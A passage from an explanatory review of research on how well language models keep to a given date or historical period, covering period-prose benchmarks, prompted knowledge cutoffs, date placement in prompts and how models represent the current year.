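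The prose is still distinguishable from authentic text. GPT-6 Astra's authenticity score of 23.7 is slightly lower than GPT-5.4's, even though its date fidelity was closer to that of real text. Its answers have the style of the right decade, but they also have a style that language models share.

Underwood and colleagues suggest that the gains in generation may be a side effect of training models to reason. That may explain the later gains, but the score had already risen 18 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, neither of which is a reasoning model.

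Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 examples from 160 period books raised its authenticity score from 11.9 to 88.4 and almost eliminated its dating error. Its generation score rose by 10 points, but its cloze score fell by 27. A small amount of fine-tuning also greatly improved GPT-4o-mini's style in 2025, but the new result shows that a better style can come with worse answers. Fine-tuning can also unintentionally move a model to another era.

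### Overdoing the past

Although the best models get the decade right, they tend to exaggerate the features of old prose that differ most from modern habits. Characters in their nineteenth-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" where real characters of the time would not, and women may become excessively pious. Underwood and colleagues say the dialogue has a "Wardour Street" coloration, after a London street once known for imitation antiques. A dating model may not penalise such exaggeration, since archaic words are good evidence of an early date.

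Other signs are less obvious. Asked for a sentence about sleeves from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s, a model described a sleeve that widened towards the elbow and ended in a lace frill, "which gives a light and graceful effect". Claude Opus 5 identified the sentence as a language model's, pointing out that a real fashion writer would have named the fabric and the type of sleeve because readers needed to know what to ask for. An authentic sentence in the same test listed piqué, linen braid, pearl buttons and Valenciennes lace, and gave no opinion.

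A phrase can also be wrong for a period even if every word in it already existed. An 1888 medical textbook calls the ventricular stroke the "real cause" of blood flow. A modern model calls the heart's contraction and relaxation the "primary driver", a phrase rare before 1960. The newer phrase also changes the meaning, since it leaves room for other explanations where "real cause" implies only one.

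Models also mix historical periods in Russian. Levchenko (2025), in *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, had 11 models transcribe scanned pages from eighteenth-century Russian books. The models often replaced old letters with their modern equivalents, but some also inserted medieval letters that Peter the Great's reform had removed decades before the books appeared. Levchenko concludes that the models treat old Russian as one category rather than a series of periods. These models were from 2024 and 2025, however, and the newer ones in *Chronologic* distinguish decades of English quite well.

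Models are better at spotting these faults than at avoiding them. Underwood and colleagues took answers that had scored below 0.5 and asked the model that wrote each one to choose between it and the real answer. The reasoning models chose the real answer 71 to 84% of the time. A user could therefore ask a model to write several versions and criticise them, but the team did not test whether this improves the result. They suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from this kind of self-criticism rather than from keeping models ignorant of later events.

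### Swapping the metadata frames

A model may score well under the correct frame even if the frame didn't help, because the question itself may reveal the period. The team therefore gave GPT-5.4 the same questions with the frames shuffled, so that a question could be paired with the date, author and genre of an unrelated book.

| Question type | Correct frame | Shuffled frame | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
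| Cloze | 89.9 | 83.7 | 6.2 |
| Generation | 68.0 | 54.3 | 13.7 |
| Knowledge | 93.1 | 85.9 | 7.2 |

Only the frames changed, so this is direct evidence that period metadata affects what a model writes. The loss was largest for generation, where many questions depend on who is supposed to be answering. A reader would prefer the answer written under the correct frame about 57% of the time, by the team's conversion to human preferences, so the effect is real but not large. GPT-5.4 probably inferred much of the context from the questions, which often include a passage or a description of a character.

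The experiment does not isolate the effect of a date, because each frame also contained other details. It also does not show how much a correct frame adds compared with no frame. A wrong frame can mislead a model, so part of the loss may come from the false information. Testing the questions with no frame, and with only the year changed, would separate these effects.

Date fidelity fell only from 94.2 to 91.0. The paper does not specify whether the target was the date in the shuffled frame or the date of the original text, so the result is hard to interpret. If the target was the date in the frame, GPT-5.4 followed a false date almost as well as a true one.

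### Writing an answer and giving it a probability

*Chronologic* has a second way of testing models whose weights are public. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to the real answer and to each of several wrong ones, rather than having it write an answer. Some of the wrong answers are factually false, and others are too modern in style. The model gets a question right if it assigns the highest probability to the real answer.

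Talkie-1930 did best here. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes it as a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford also built a "modern twin" with the same design but trained on web text, which makes the effect of the training data easier to see. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right.

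| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's modern twin, base | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

On cloze and generation questions, modern models can score below chance because they assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern prose than to the real one. Including the date in the frame was not enough to make period prose the more likely continuation. Qwen's larger model did hardly better than its smaller one, but fine-tuning the smaller one on 119 books brought its cloze score close to Talkie's.

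When the models wrote their own answers, the ranking reversed. After instruction tuning, Talkie scored 32.9 for generation, which was higher than GPT-4o's score but less than half of GPT-6 Astra's. Free generation shows that a model can produce at least one suitable answer, perhaps after long reasoning, while likelihood scoring shows whether its probabilities resemble those of the period's writing.

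Likelihood scoring bears more directly on the argument that a language model is a predictor, because Hubinger and colleagues reason about which texts a prompt makes probable. A reasoning model might write good 1871 prose by deliberately avoiding modern phrases, without treating 1871 as the most likely date of the text. On this evidence, a metadata frame only weakly conditions the modern models tested. This finding may not hold for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, which do not provide access to the probabilities that likelihood scoring requires.

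The wording of the frames may also have worked against the modern models. A typical frame begins "The following question is based on" a certain book. This resembles a modern quiz about an old book, so a model would be quite likely to predict a modern answer. A bare passage with the original title page might have shifted the probabilities further toward period answers.

Historians could also use accurate probabilities from a model. A researcher could take advice from a 1910 book on manners, vary the date or country in the frame, and see where the advice becomes more or less probable. Underwood and colleagues do not consider any of the tested models good enough for this yet.

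### What period training does not fix

Training a model only on old text does not by itself determine which year it treats as the present. Breen (2026), in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. Talkie sometimes named Herbert Hoover as the current US president and sometimes James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. In *Chronologic*, however, Talkie's prose sounded about 13 years too modern for the requested dates. The two results are compatible, since one concerns the year Talkie states without context and the other concerns its style when given a target date.

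Talkie can also reproduce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, because Levine and colleagues' filter missed some later text in the training data. Its conversational training added another modern influence. The team began with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar old books, but then used Claude to judge Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version answered in numbered lists, like a web article.

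Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when they trained TypewriterLM to follow instructions. They built the example answers from passages published before 1913, allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". They argue that a modern model asked to write the answers in old language would still show modern habits in its choice of words, even if it mentioned no later fact.

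### Questions that nobody could answer yet

The most direct test of later knowledge in *Chronologic* is a set of 62 abstention questions. One asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, from the perspective of a radio handbook published in 1924. Such antennas did not exist until the 1940s, so the correct answer is "insufficient information". The prompt advises the model to give this answer if nobody could have answered the question in the stated context.

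The paper and its appendices give no separate score for the abstention questions, only a combined one for all 234 knowledge, inference and abstention questions. If the combined score is a simple average, it still limits how badly some models can have done on abstention. GPT-6 Astra lost about 9 points out of 234, so it scored at least 85% on the abstention questions even if it lost all 9 there. The same calculation gives at least 93% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose combined score was 98.2. GPT-4o lost about 82 points, so it could have failed every abstention question.

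A model could not reach these scores by always claiming ignorance. It would score about 26%, because the other 172 questions have answers. But the prompt mentions the option to abstain, and a model can recognise a later invention fairly easily once it knows to look for one. The result does not show whether the same model would keep later knowledge out of an ordinary passage about radio.

### Sounding old while knowing what came later

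The dating and authenticity scores measure style, but a model can imitate the style of 1820 while its predictions still draw on later text. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, tested this with word meanings. They divided books from 1750 to 1940 into five periods. For each period, they trained a small model from scratch on 10 million tokens and fine-tuned the existing model Llama 3 8B on the same text.

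The models then had to complete sentences from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which records when each sense of a word first appeared. A model for 1750–1820 should be able to complete sentences that use senses from 1820 or earlier, but not those that use later senses. Fittschen and colleagues counted a completion as correct if the right word was among the model's top 100 choices. Since a more fluent model would do better on all the sentences, they divided each model's success rate on later senses by its rate on earlier ones.

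Even after this adjustment, the fine-tuned models correctly completed too many sentences that used words in their later senses. For example, the fine-tuned model for 1750–1820 ranked "pound" as the most likely word in a sentence that used it in a sense connected with cars, while the model trained from scratch gave the word a very low probability. But a correct completion did not always prove leakage. Both models ranked "silver" fairly high in a sentence where it meant a silver medal. That sentence also mentioned gold, which could have prompted the word.

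Fine-tuning on old text teaches a model how people wrote at the time, but it does not necessarily remove what the model learned before. GPT-4o-mini's divergence of 0.002 after fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that it lost its knowledge of later periods.

### Judges and sources

*Chronologic* uses Claude models to judge substance, so it did not score Anthropic's models. On the simpler questions, the judge accepted known wrong answers about 3% of the time and rejected known correct ones about 4% of the time. On the harder questions, six people compared 90 pairs of answers, with two people per pair. They agreed with each other on 67% of the pairs and with the scoring system on 69%. The system seems about as reliable as another human reader, which is not very reliable for a single answer but may be good enough for averages over hundreds.

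More human judging may not settle the matter, because experts also misjudge genuine text. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) showed two English scholars ten genuine Victorian passages and ten from a model trained on text from 1800 to 1875. The scholars mistook 40 to 50% of the genuine passages for machine text. One thought "brick-and-mortar" dated from the 1990s, so he rejected a passage by Dickens. He also accepted a generated passage about parish life as genuine because it was boring. Two readers are far too few to estimate an error rate, but their mistakes show why a human verdict on a single passage is weak evidence.

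The questions also cover only one language and one century, so they do not test whether a model can write as if from 2015. Within that century, about two thirds of the questions concern the years after 1880, and the benchmark mostly represents people who could publish. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (Poibeau, 2026) argues that historical models reproduce the patterns of surviving archives, which depend on who could write and what later generations preserved. A model could therefore match every document in *Chronologic* and still misrepresent what most people in 1850 thought.

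## How wording, position and choice of date change the result

Most of the experiments so far used only a few prompts, so their results could depend on the wording and position of the date. Swapping the metadata frames in *Chronologic* changed what GPT-5.4 wrote, but each frame mixed a date with other details. Other studies vary the prompt in smaller steps, and some of the effects are large. Adding one sentence raised GPT-4o's success with a prompted cutoff by 14 percentage points, and moving a date from the system prompt into the question changed most of GPT-6's answers. Changing the day arbitrarily can also alter scores on questions unrelated to time.

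### Restating the cutoff before answering

Asai and colleagues tried to strengthen the prompted cutoff by having the model write a sentence or two before its answer. They took the plain prompt from *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, which allows only an answer, and added one or both of two tasks.

In Self-Recall, the model restates its cutoff. The instruction is "Output ONE short self-positioning statement that makes your stance explicit", and a typical response is "My knowledge is limited to information publicly available up to December 31, 2004."

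In Question-Recall, the model first recalls dated facts. The instruction begins "Output ONE short overview of any events, facts, or conditions relevant to this question". The model should give the year of each, or write that nothing notable happened before the cutoff.

Neither task gives the model new information. Asai and colleagues meant them to influence which facts the model uses, and kept each to one sentence so that the model would not reason at length. They compared the tasks with a standard step-by-step prompt, which tells the model to think through the question in writing.

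The table shows results for the questions about consequences of later events, such as the year of the Tokyo Olympics. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the expected option out of four.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cutoff | 50.5% | 39.0% | 61.6% |
| Step by step | 25.1% | 32.6% | 61.2% |
| Self-Recall | 64.6% | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| Question-Recall | 55.1% | 43.6% | 68.9% |
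| Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 66.4% | 58.6% | 70.2% |

Restating the cutoff accounts for most of GPT-4o's improvement. The added sentence only repeats information already in the prompt, so the plain prompt clearly did not produce the model's best performance. Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score. Asai and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads the model to recall later facts about the question and then return to its usual answer.

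In one example that fits this explanation, the model was asked when YouTube's Partner Program launched, with a cutoff of 2005. Under the step-by-step prompt, it wrote that YouTube was founded in 2005 and started the programme in 2007, then answered 2007. With Self-Recall, it chose the expected answer, "Never launched".

That answer also shows a weakness in the test. YouTube did not exist in 2004, so someone from that year would not have understood the question, let alone known that the programme never launched. A model can pass this item by denying everything. Another question, with a cutoff of 2010, is which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. The expected answer is Morocco, the original host, but the organisers only chose it in January 2011.

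Self-Recall also made GPT-4o pick more answers that were wrong at any date. A looser score counts every answer except the real one as a success, so the difference between the two scores is the share of questions on which the model picked such an answer. That share rose from 6% with the plain prompt to 13% with Self-Recall. Restating the cutoff was therefore more reliable at moving GPT-4o away from the real answer than at moving it to the expected one.

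### The same prompt with different scores

The plain prompt gave GPT-4o very different results in the two studies, even though the questions came from the same sets.

| GPT-4o with the plain prompt | Facts that changed | Consequences of later events |
|---|---|---|
| *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* | 86% | 14% |
| Asai and colleagues, strict score | 65% | 51% |

The large gap between facts and consequences in the earlier study had mostly disappeared. Asai and colleagues do not explain why, but their appendices describe two differences in method that could have contributed.

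The earlier study describes two answer options and counts any change of answer as a success. Asai and colleagues used four options for the consequence questions. Extra options make it easier to avoid the real answer, which raises the score that counts any change, but they do not obviously make it easier to find the expected answer.

Asai and colleagues also removed every question in these two sets that any of their three models got wrong without a cutoff. If a model wrongly dates the Tokyo Olympics to 2020, it will give that answer with or without a cutoff, and the earlier scoring counts the unchanged answer as a failure. Removing such questions raises the score. Among the factual questions, the filter may have lowered the score, because it keeps only facts that all three models answered correctly, and well-known facts may be harder to suppress.

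Filtering probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If GPT-4o answered each question the same way in both studies, the filter would have had to remove at least 71% of the consequence questions to raise its score from 14.4% to 50.5%. The answer format, or a different version of GPT-4o, may explain the rest. Comparing prompts within one of these studies is therefore much safer than comparing scores between them. Neither 14% nor 51% is a general measure of how well GPT-4o keeps to a date.

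### How far the cutoff is from the event

Asai and colleagues also moved the cutoff while keeping the question fixed. For each of their 900 events, they asked Llama 3.3 70B whether an event of that name had ever occurred. They kept only events that the model could date correctly without a cutoff, so it could not fail because it didn't know the event. They then set the cutoff to the year of the event and to each of the nine years before it. The correct answer was always "No".

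| Prompt | Same year | 1 year before | 5 years before | 9 years before | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cutoff | 67.3% | 69.7% | 72.3% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| Step by step | 85.8% | 83.1% | 81.1% | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Self-Recall | 79.4% | 80.6% | 81.8% | 83.3% | 81.6% |
| Both recalls | 91.0% | 91.0% | 89.0% | 89.2% | 89.5% |

With the plain prompt, Llama did better when the cutoff was further from the event. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked for the dates of unexpected events. The effect of distance is modest here, at under 8 points over nine years, and it nearly disappears when the model uses both recalls. The model then usually writes down the year of the event or the facts around it, which may make a close comparison easier.

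Step-by-step reasoning improved the result by 10 points on average, although the same prompt had lowered Llama's score on the consequence questions. The tasks require different reasoning. If the model recalls that a battle took place in 1805 and the cutoff is 1800, it only has to compare the two dates, but in the Olympics question the date it recalls is the wrong answer.

The correct answer in this test is always "No", and Asai and colleagues report no scores for events from before the cutoff, so the test cannot show whether a model would answer "No" about any event. Some of the improvement from the recall prompts could therefore come from a general increase in "No" answers.

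### How to write a date

Small differences in date format can also matter. Herel, Mikolov and colleagues (2024), in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, collected over 8,000 news events from 2018 to 2024 and placed different dates in front of each headline. They took the date that made the whole text most probable as the model's answer. They compared wordings on a tenth of the events, using three small models.

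| Wording | Right year |
|---|---|
| "It is 14 March, 2022." | 31.5% |
| "14.March.2022," | 29.6% |
| "On March 14, 2022," | 26.9% |
| "2022-March-14:" | 26.7% |

Every wording did better than the 14% expected from guessing among seven years, and the best beat the worst by about 5 percentage points. These are only the most successful of the wordings that Herel and colleagues tried, so the full range was probably wider. Accuracy on the exact day was no higher than 0.5% for any wording.

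The method cannot fully separate the wording of a date from its meaning. The score for a dated headline is

log P(date, event) = log P(date) + log P(event | date)

Only the last term measures how well the event fits the date. A model may also assign a higher probability to "It is 14 March, 2022" because that year followed "It is" more often in its training data, regardless of the headline. The last term alone would therefore be the better measure for temporal conditioning.

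Rewording the event had a larger effect. Herel and colleagues report that Gemma 2 27B, the most accurate model they tested, gave the right year for only 39% of paraphrases of events it had originally dated correctly. A researcher who changes both the date format and the rest of the prompt would therefore find it hard to tell which change affected the result.

An actual date can also work better than a description of one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a base model has learned both the former and the current holder of a post, such as chief executive, but assigns a higher probability to the former. They compared adding a short date prefix of the form "In 2022:" to the question with adding an instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact.

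| Base model | Newer holder with date prefix | Newer holder with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 19% |

Base models have no training in following instructions, so they should respond better to a date that resembles one in an ordinary document, as a predictor that infers the time of writing would. But the comparison favours the date prefix, because Hossain and colleagues selected cases in which a question beginning "As of" a date had already made the newer holder more probable. Perhaps more surprisingly, changing "As of" to "In" brought back the older answer in 19 to 39% of these cases.

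They also looked for the effect inside the models by copying the activity at the last token of the dated question into the undated one, at a single layer of the network. At the most sensitive layer, this switched the answer in 72 to 85% of cases. Adding the average change in activity that a date produces switched 29 to 62% of answers, and adding a random change of the same size switched 18 to 31%. Almost any disturbance can therefore change some of the answers.

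Both studies measure whether a date helps a model match a fact to the right time, but not whether the date stops the model from using later facts. Moving a model towards newer information may also be easier than moving it towards older information.

### Today's date in the system prompt or in the question

Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 on July 1, 2025, which changed the correct province for thousands of addresses. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province an old address belongs to. Twenty of the models had learned of the reform, in the sense that they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned it. When the question didn't mention the reform, 14 of these 20 answered from the old provinces, giving the new province alone at most 11% of the time.

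Phan and Nguyen then put the current date at different positions in the models' input. The addresses did not include a province, so the models had to recall it. The table shows how often they named only the old province when reasoning was off.

| Where the current date appeared | Answers naming only the old province |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78–100% |
| "Today is ..." in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models |
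| Earlier turn of the conversation, or result of a date tool | 69–99% |
| "As of ..." in the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models |

Providers usually put the date in the system prompt, but a date there had little effect on most models. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 5.5, with a share of 19%, and Claude Opus 4.7, with 31%. When the question included "as of", Sonnet's share fell to 1%, and GPT-6's was 74 points lower than with today's date in its system prompt.

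These two prompts differ in both wording and position, so Phan and Nguyen also tried the other two combinations. "Today is" worked better in the question than in the system prompt for six of the eight models, by 14 to 76 points. An "as of" instruction in the system prompt helped only three models and made one worse. Position therefore matters apart from wording, and changing the wording while leaving the date in the system prompt is much less reliable.

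This may be because a date in the system prompt describes the situation, while a date in the question limits what the question is about. An agent may also never look up the date. When Phan and Nguyen offered six models a date tool without telling them to use it, five never called it. The sixth called it for 29% of the questions and still gave the old province each time.

Some of a date's effect is unrelated to its meaning. For addresses that named the old province, Claude Opus 5.5 put the new province first in 65% of answers, and adding a prefix with no relevant content raised this to 92%. Even the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" changed some individual results by up to 45 points.

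Phan and Nguyen chose to run these placement tests after seeing their main results. They ran them mostly once per model, on 80 addresses. The largest differences are probably real, since six models showed differences in the same direction on 300 addresses. Repeated runs of the same questions varied by up to 10 points, so smaller differences may not be real.

The finding about position concerns a present date and newer facts, but there is some evidence that position also matters for past dates. In a test by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o almost entirely ignored a 2010 cutoff in the system prompt but often declined to answer when the same cutoff was in the user's message. For a request about March 1995, putting the date in the question is therefore a better first choice than putting it only in the system prompt.

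### Why most models could not fail the past-date test

Phan and Nguyen also tested a system prompt that gave today's date as January 1, 2025, six months before the reform. With this prompt, every model named only the old province for 80 to 100% of the addresses. Most of the models had already been answering that way before the past date was added, so the high percentages are not strong evidence of temporal conditioning.

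The useful quantity is the change that the past date causes:

effect = share of old answers with the past date − share with no date

Of the 16 models tested, 12 already gave old answers 89 to 100% of the time without a date. Adding a date could raise that share by at most 11 percentage points. A model that ignored the date completely would have looked just as successful as one that followed it perfectly.

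Claude Opus 5.5 is the informative case because it was clearly using the new map when given no date, and stopped when the prompt placed it before the reform. It named only the old province for 6% of the addresses with no date, and for at least 80% with the January date.

Outside that 6%, Opus often named both provinces rather than the new one alone. The right response still leaves out the new province, because nobody on January 1, 2025 could have named the outcome of a reform adopted that June. Opus reasoned before answering even at the lowest setting, so this result may not apply to models that answer immediately.

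A hidden date can create the same effect in another model, Muse-Glimmer-30B. The software that formats its prompts normally adds the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff. With both included, Muse-Glimmer named only the new province for 55% of the addresses. Without them, it named only the new province for 9% and only the old one for 89%. Putting a past date in the same place raised the share of old answers to 99%. The past date therefore looks very effective compared with the ordinary prompt, but removing the current date and cutoff has almost the same effect.

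A past date did not always have a stronger effect in the question than in the system prompt. "As of January 2025" produced 88 to 100% old answers from nine of 11 models, but only 45 to 46% from GPT-6-Luna and Tencent's HY4. Phan and Nguyen do not explain these exceptions, but a date so close to the reform may have cued recall of it.

A better test of past dates would use facts for which the model already prefers the newer answer, so that the earlier date has to overcome that preference, as it did for Opus. Most users of temporal conditioning also face this situation, because a model asked about shopping from home will usually mention online shops unless the prompt prevents it.

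### Arbitrary days also change scores

A date can affect a model even when it should make no difference. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models standard test questions that didn't depend on the date. They changed only the current date in the system prompt, using dates throughout 2024. The table compares each model's best day with its worst.

| Task | Average gap between best and worst day | Largest gap |
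|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Mathematics problems | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Writing computer code | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

On a test of 198 difficult science questions, one model got 12 more right with the best-scoring date than with the worst. The models gave identical output when the date stayed the same, so the differences came from the date.

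Scores did not rise or fall consistently over the year, and a day that was good for one model was no more likely than chance to be good for another. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues left the date out, multiple-choice scores were within the range they had already seen with dates included. The date behaves like noise that differs for each model and test.

The gap between the best and worst of several hundred dates is larger than the difference a researcher would usually see. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of multiple-choice questions, that gap was 2.1 points, but the reported spread implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so two dates chosen at random would typically differ by a little over half a point. Reordering the answer options had about the same effect as changing the date.

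The model was unsure of most of the answers that changed. Llama 3.1 8B assigned an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same on every date and 42% to those that changed. Answers to questions about a past period may be especially likely to change, because a model with two versions of a fact can be close to undecided between them.

Users may not know that the prompt already contains a date. The standard prompt formats for Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS insert the current date, and some providers add one on their own servers. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sent Qwen3 an empty system prompt through a commercial service, the model still gave the right date. A user who writes "today is March 14, 1995" may therefore be adding a second, conflicting date. A simple precaution is to ask the model for the date with an empty system prompt, although it might not mention a date it has received.

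### Controls for an experiment with dates

A researcher who compares one date in 1995 with one date in 2025 cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the period or from those particular days. Using several dates from each period solves this. The correct answer should be the same for every date within a period, so that any differences in results within that period show the noise.

Let A and B be the average scores for the two periods, n the number of dates used in each, and s the standard deviation between dates within a period. The difference A − B has a standard error, the typical size of a difference due to noise alone, of about

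SE = s × √(2/n)

As an invented example, suppose s is 2 points and the 1995 prompts score 4 points higher. With one date per period, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the difference could easily be noise. With ten dates per period, the standard error is 0.9 points, and the same difference would be good evidence of an effect.

A comparison prompt with no date would also help, because it would reveal cases like the Vietnamese addresses, where most models already gave the old answer. A prompt that replaces the date with an irrelevant sentence of similar length would help too, because the content-free prefix also changed answers in *ViAdminShift*.

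Some earlier results are too large for this kind of noise to explain. An arbitrary change of day never moved a score by more than about 14 points, while the January date moved Claude Opus 5.5 by at least 74. Smaller effects are harder to separate from noise. Eliseev and Seleznev concluded that none of their modern models passed when two prompts differed only in the forecast date. Ordinary sensitivity to dates could contribute to such a failure, and testing a few neighbouring dates would show how much. The loss of 6 to 14 points from swapped metadata frames has also not been compared with the effect of equally arbitrary changes to the frames.

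Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put only 2024 dates into system prompts, always in the same format and position. They also tested GPT-5.1 during a week in December 2025, when the provider supplied the date, but they tried no dates before 2024. The noise could be larger or smaller for 1913 or 1995, so researchers should measure it for their own model and questions instead of relying on these figures.

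### Whether reasoning helps

Studies appear to disagree about whether reasoning helps a model keep to a date, partly because they test different things. Some use reasoning models, whose training changes how they reach an answer, while others use a step-by-step prompt, which only asks an existing model to write more. The studies also use different measures, with some scoring the model's stated answer and others looking for hidden knowledge in how accurate its forecasts are.

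| Study | Comparison | What it measures | Result with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* | Reasoning models with others | Answers about consequences | Much better |
| Asai and colleagues | Step-by-step prompt with plain prompt | Answers about consequences | Worse for GPT-4o and Llama, unchanged for gpt-oss |
| Asai and colleagues | Step-by-step prompt with plain prompt | Whether an event has occurred | Better for Llama |
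| Li and colleagues | Reasoning models with others | Leakage in forecasts | Somewhat worse |
| Li and colleagues | Step-by-step prompt with direct answer | Leakage in forecasts | Little change |
| Phan and Nguyen | Reasoning on with reasoning off | Use of a current date in the question | Better |

The results on consequences are compatible. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did worse when they wrote out their steps, but the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b had the highest score with the plain prompt and was unaffected by the step-by-step one. It already reasons before it answers, so being told to do so adds little. Reasoning training may teach a model to detect when a recalled fact conflicts with the cutoff and try again, whereas an ordinary model continues from whatever it has just written. No study in the table tested this explanation directly.

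Reasoning also seems to depend on a clear date. In the Vietnamese test, when the question included "as of" and the current date, seven of eight models with reasoning on never named only the old province. Without a date, models still gave old provinces even with reasoning on. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the new province alone 51% of the time with reasoning off and 9% with it on, partly because it began to name both. When today's date appeared only in the system prompt, GPT-6 and Kimi K3 still named only the old province for 70 to 78% of the addresses with reasoning on.

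An improvement in a model's stated answers does not mean that less later knowledge leaks into its forecasts. A model can use reasoning to work out the expected answer to a question about the Olympics, but a forecast has no expected answer, and the model can write a sensible argument for either 4% or 15%. Li and colleagues found that this argument usually contained no later facts, even when knowledge of those facts had improved the forecast.

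A model can also reveal later knowledge in its reasoning and still give a final answer that fits its cutoff. Asai and colleagues give an example in which a model with a cutoff at the end of 2020 has to say whether El Salvador uses Bitcoin as legal tender. Under the step-by-step prompt, it wrote that the country's legislature had passed the law on June 9, 2021, then said it had no information from after 2020 and answered "No". The test scores only the final answer, so this counts as a success. With Question-Recall, the model made a subtler error on the same question, writing in its overview that plans for the change already existed in 2020.

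Step-by-step prompts also increase the noise from arbitrary dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's multiple-choice scores varied more when it wrote out its reasoning, because a small change in the first few words can change the rest of the argument. A study that adds written reasoning to a dated prompt therefore needs more control dates to detect the same effect.

Self-Recall and Question-Recall improved stated answers without long reasoning, but Asai and colleagues did not test them on forecasts. A model that writes "My knowledge ends in 2004" before a forecast may still use knowledge of events in 2005.

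## How models represent the current year

Changing the wording or position of a date can change a model's answers, but the answers alone do not show what changed inside the model. To find out, van Adrichem and colleagues measured both the year a model states as current and the year its verb tenses imply. The two usually agree in an ordinary assistant, but a dated prompt can make them differ.

### Two measures of the current year

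The declarative year is the year a model gives when a user asks what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers.

The associative year comes from phrases of the form "In 1960 there". It is the first year for which a verb in the present or future is likelier to come next than a verb in the past:

associative year = min { y : P(was, were | "In y there") < P(is, are, will | "In y there") }

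The probabilities below are invented. The last two columns imagine that a system prompt gives the current year as 1995.

| Year in the phrase | Past, no date | Present or future, no date | Past, 1995 prompt | Present or future, 1995 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 2021 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 2022 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 2023 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
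| 2024 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

Without a date in the prompt, the crossover to present and future verbs comes in 2023. The 1995 prompt makes these verbs slightly more likely in every row, but the associative year is still 2023. To follow the prompt fully, the model would have to prefer "is", "are" or "will" for all 28 years from 1995 to 2022. The associative year therefore doesn't reflect small effects of a prompt, but it would change a lot if a prompt worked properly.

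### Where the two years come from

Across 13 base models, the associative year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. An older method, which finds the month whose versions of documents a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years.

Much of this comes from the training text. Two OLMo2 models were trained first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, more selective one. Between the two stages, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. The year calculated by simply counting which verbs follow "In [year] there" in the same text moved from 2020 to 2024. The associative year may therefore reflect habits of wording rather than a richer estimate of the date. However, a similar shift appeared in sentences that put the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2015", so the effect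 is not only a matter of which word comes next.

The written year seems essential. When the prompt named an event instead of a year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the past tense remained more likely, even for events after the training data ended. A user who sets the period only by describing events may not get verb tenses that match it.

The declarative year becomes stable later, during assistant training. The base version of OLMo2-1B gave years that averaged 2011 across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first stage of assistant training, it gave 2023 every time, and its average confidence in the year rose from 6% to 60%.

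To find out why, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this training with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still answered consistently, but with 2021. When they added a fixed number to all the years in the examples, the model's answer shifted by almost exactly that number. Apparently, learning to follow instructions makes the answer consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine which year the model gives.

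### What a dated prompt moves

The success rates of 94.6% for the stated year and 1.7% for verb tense come from a version of OLMo2-1B that had already been trained with the system prompt "The current year is 2023". This training nearly doubled the success rate for the stated year, which was 50.7% without it, but barely changed the rate for verb tense, which was 1.4%.

The 1.7% success rate overstates the result for past dates. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 for all 351 target years given in the prompts, so it never matched a target before 2019.

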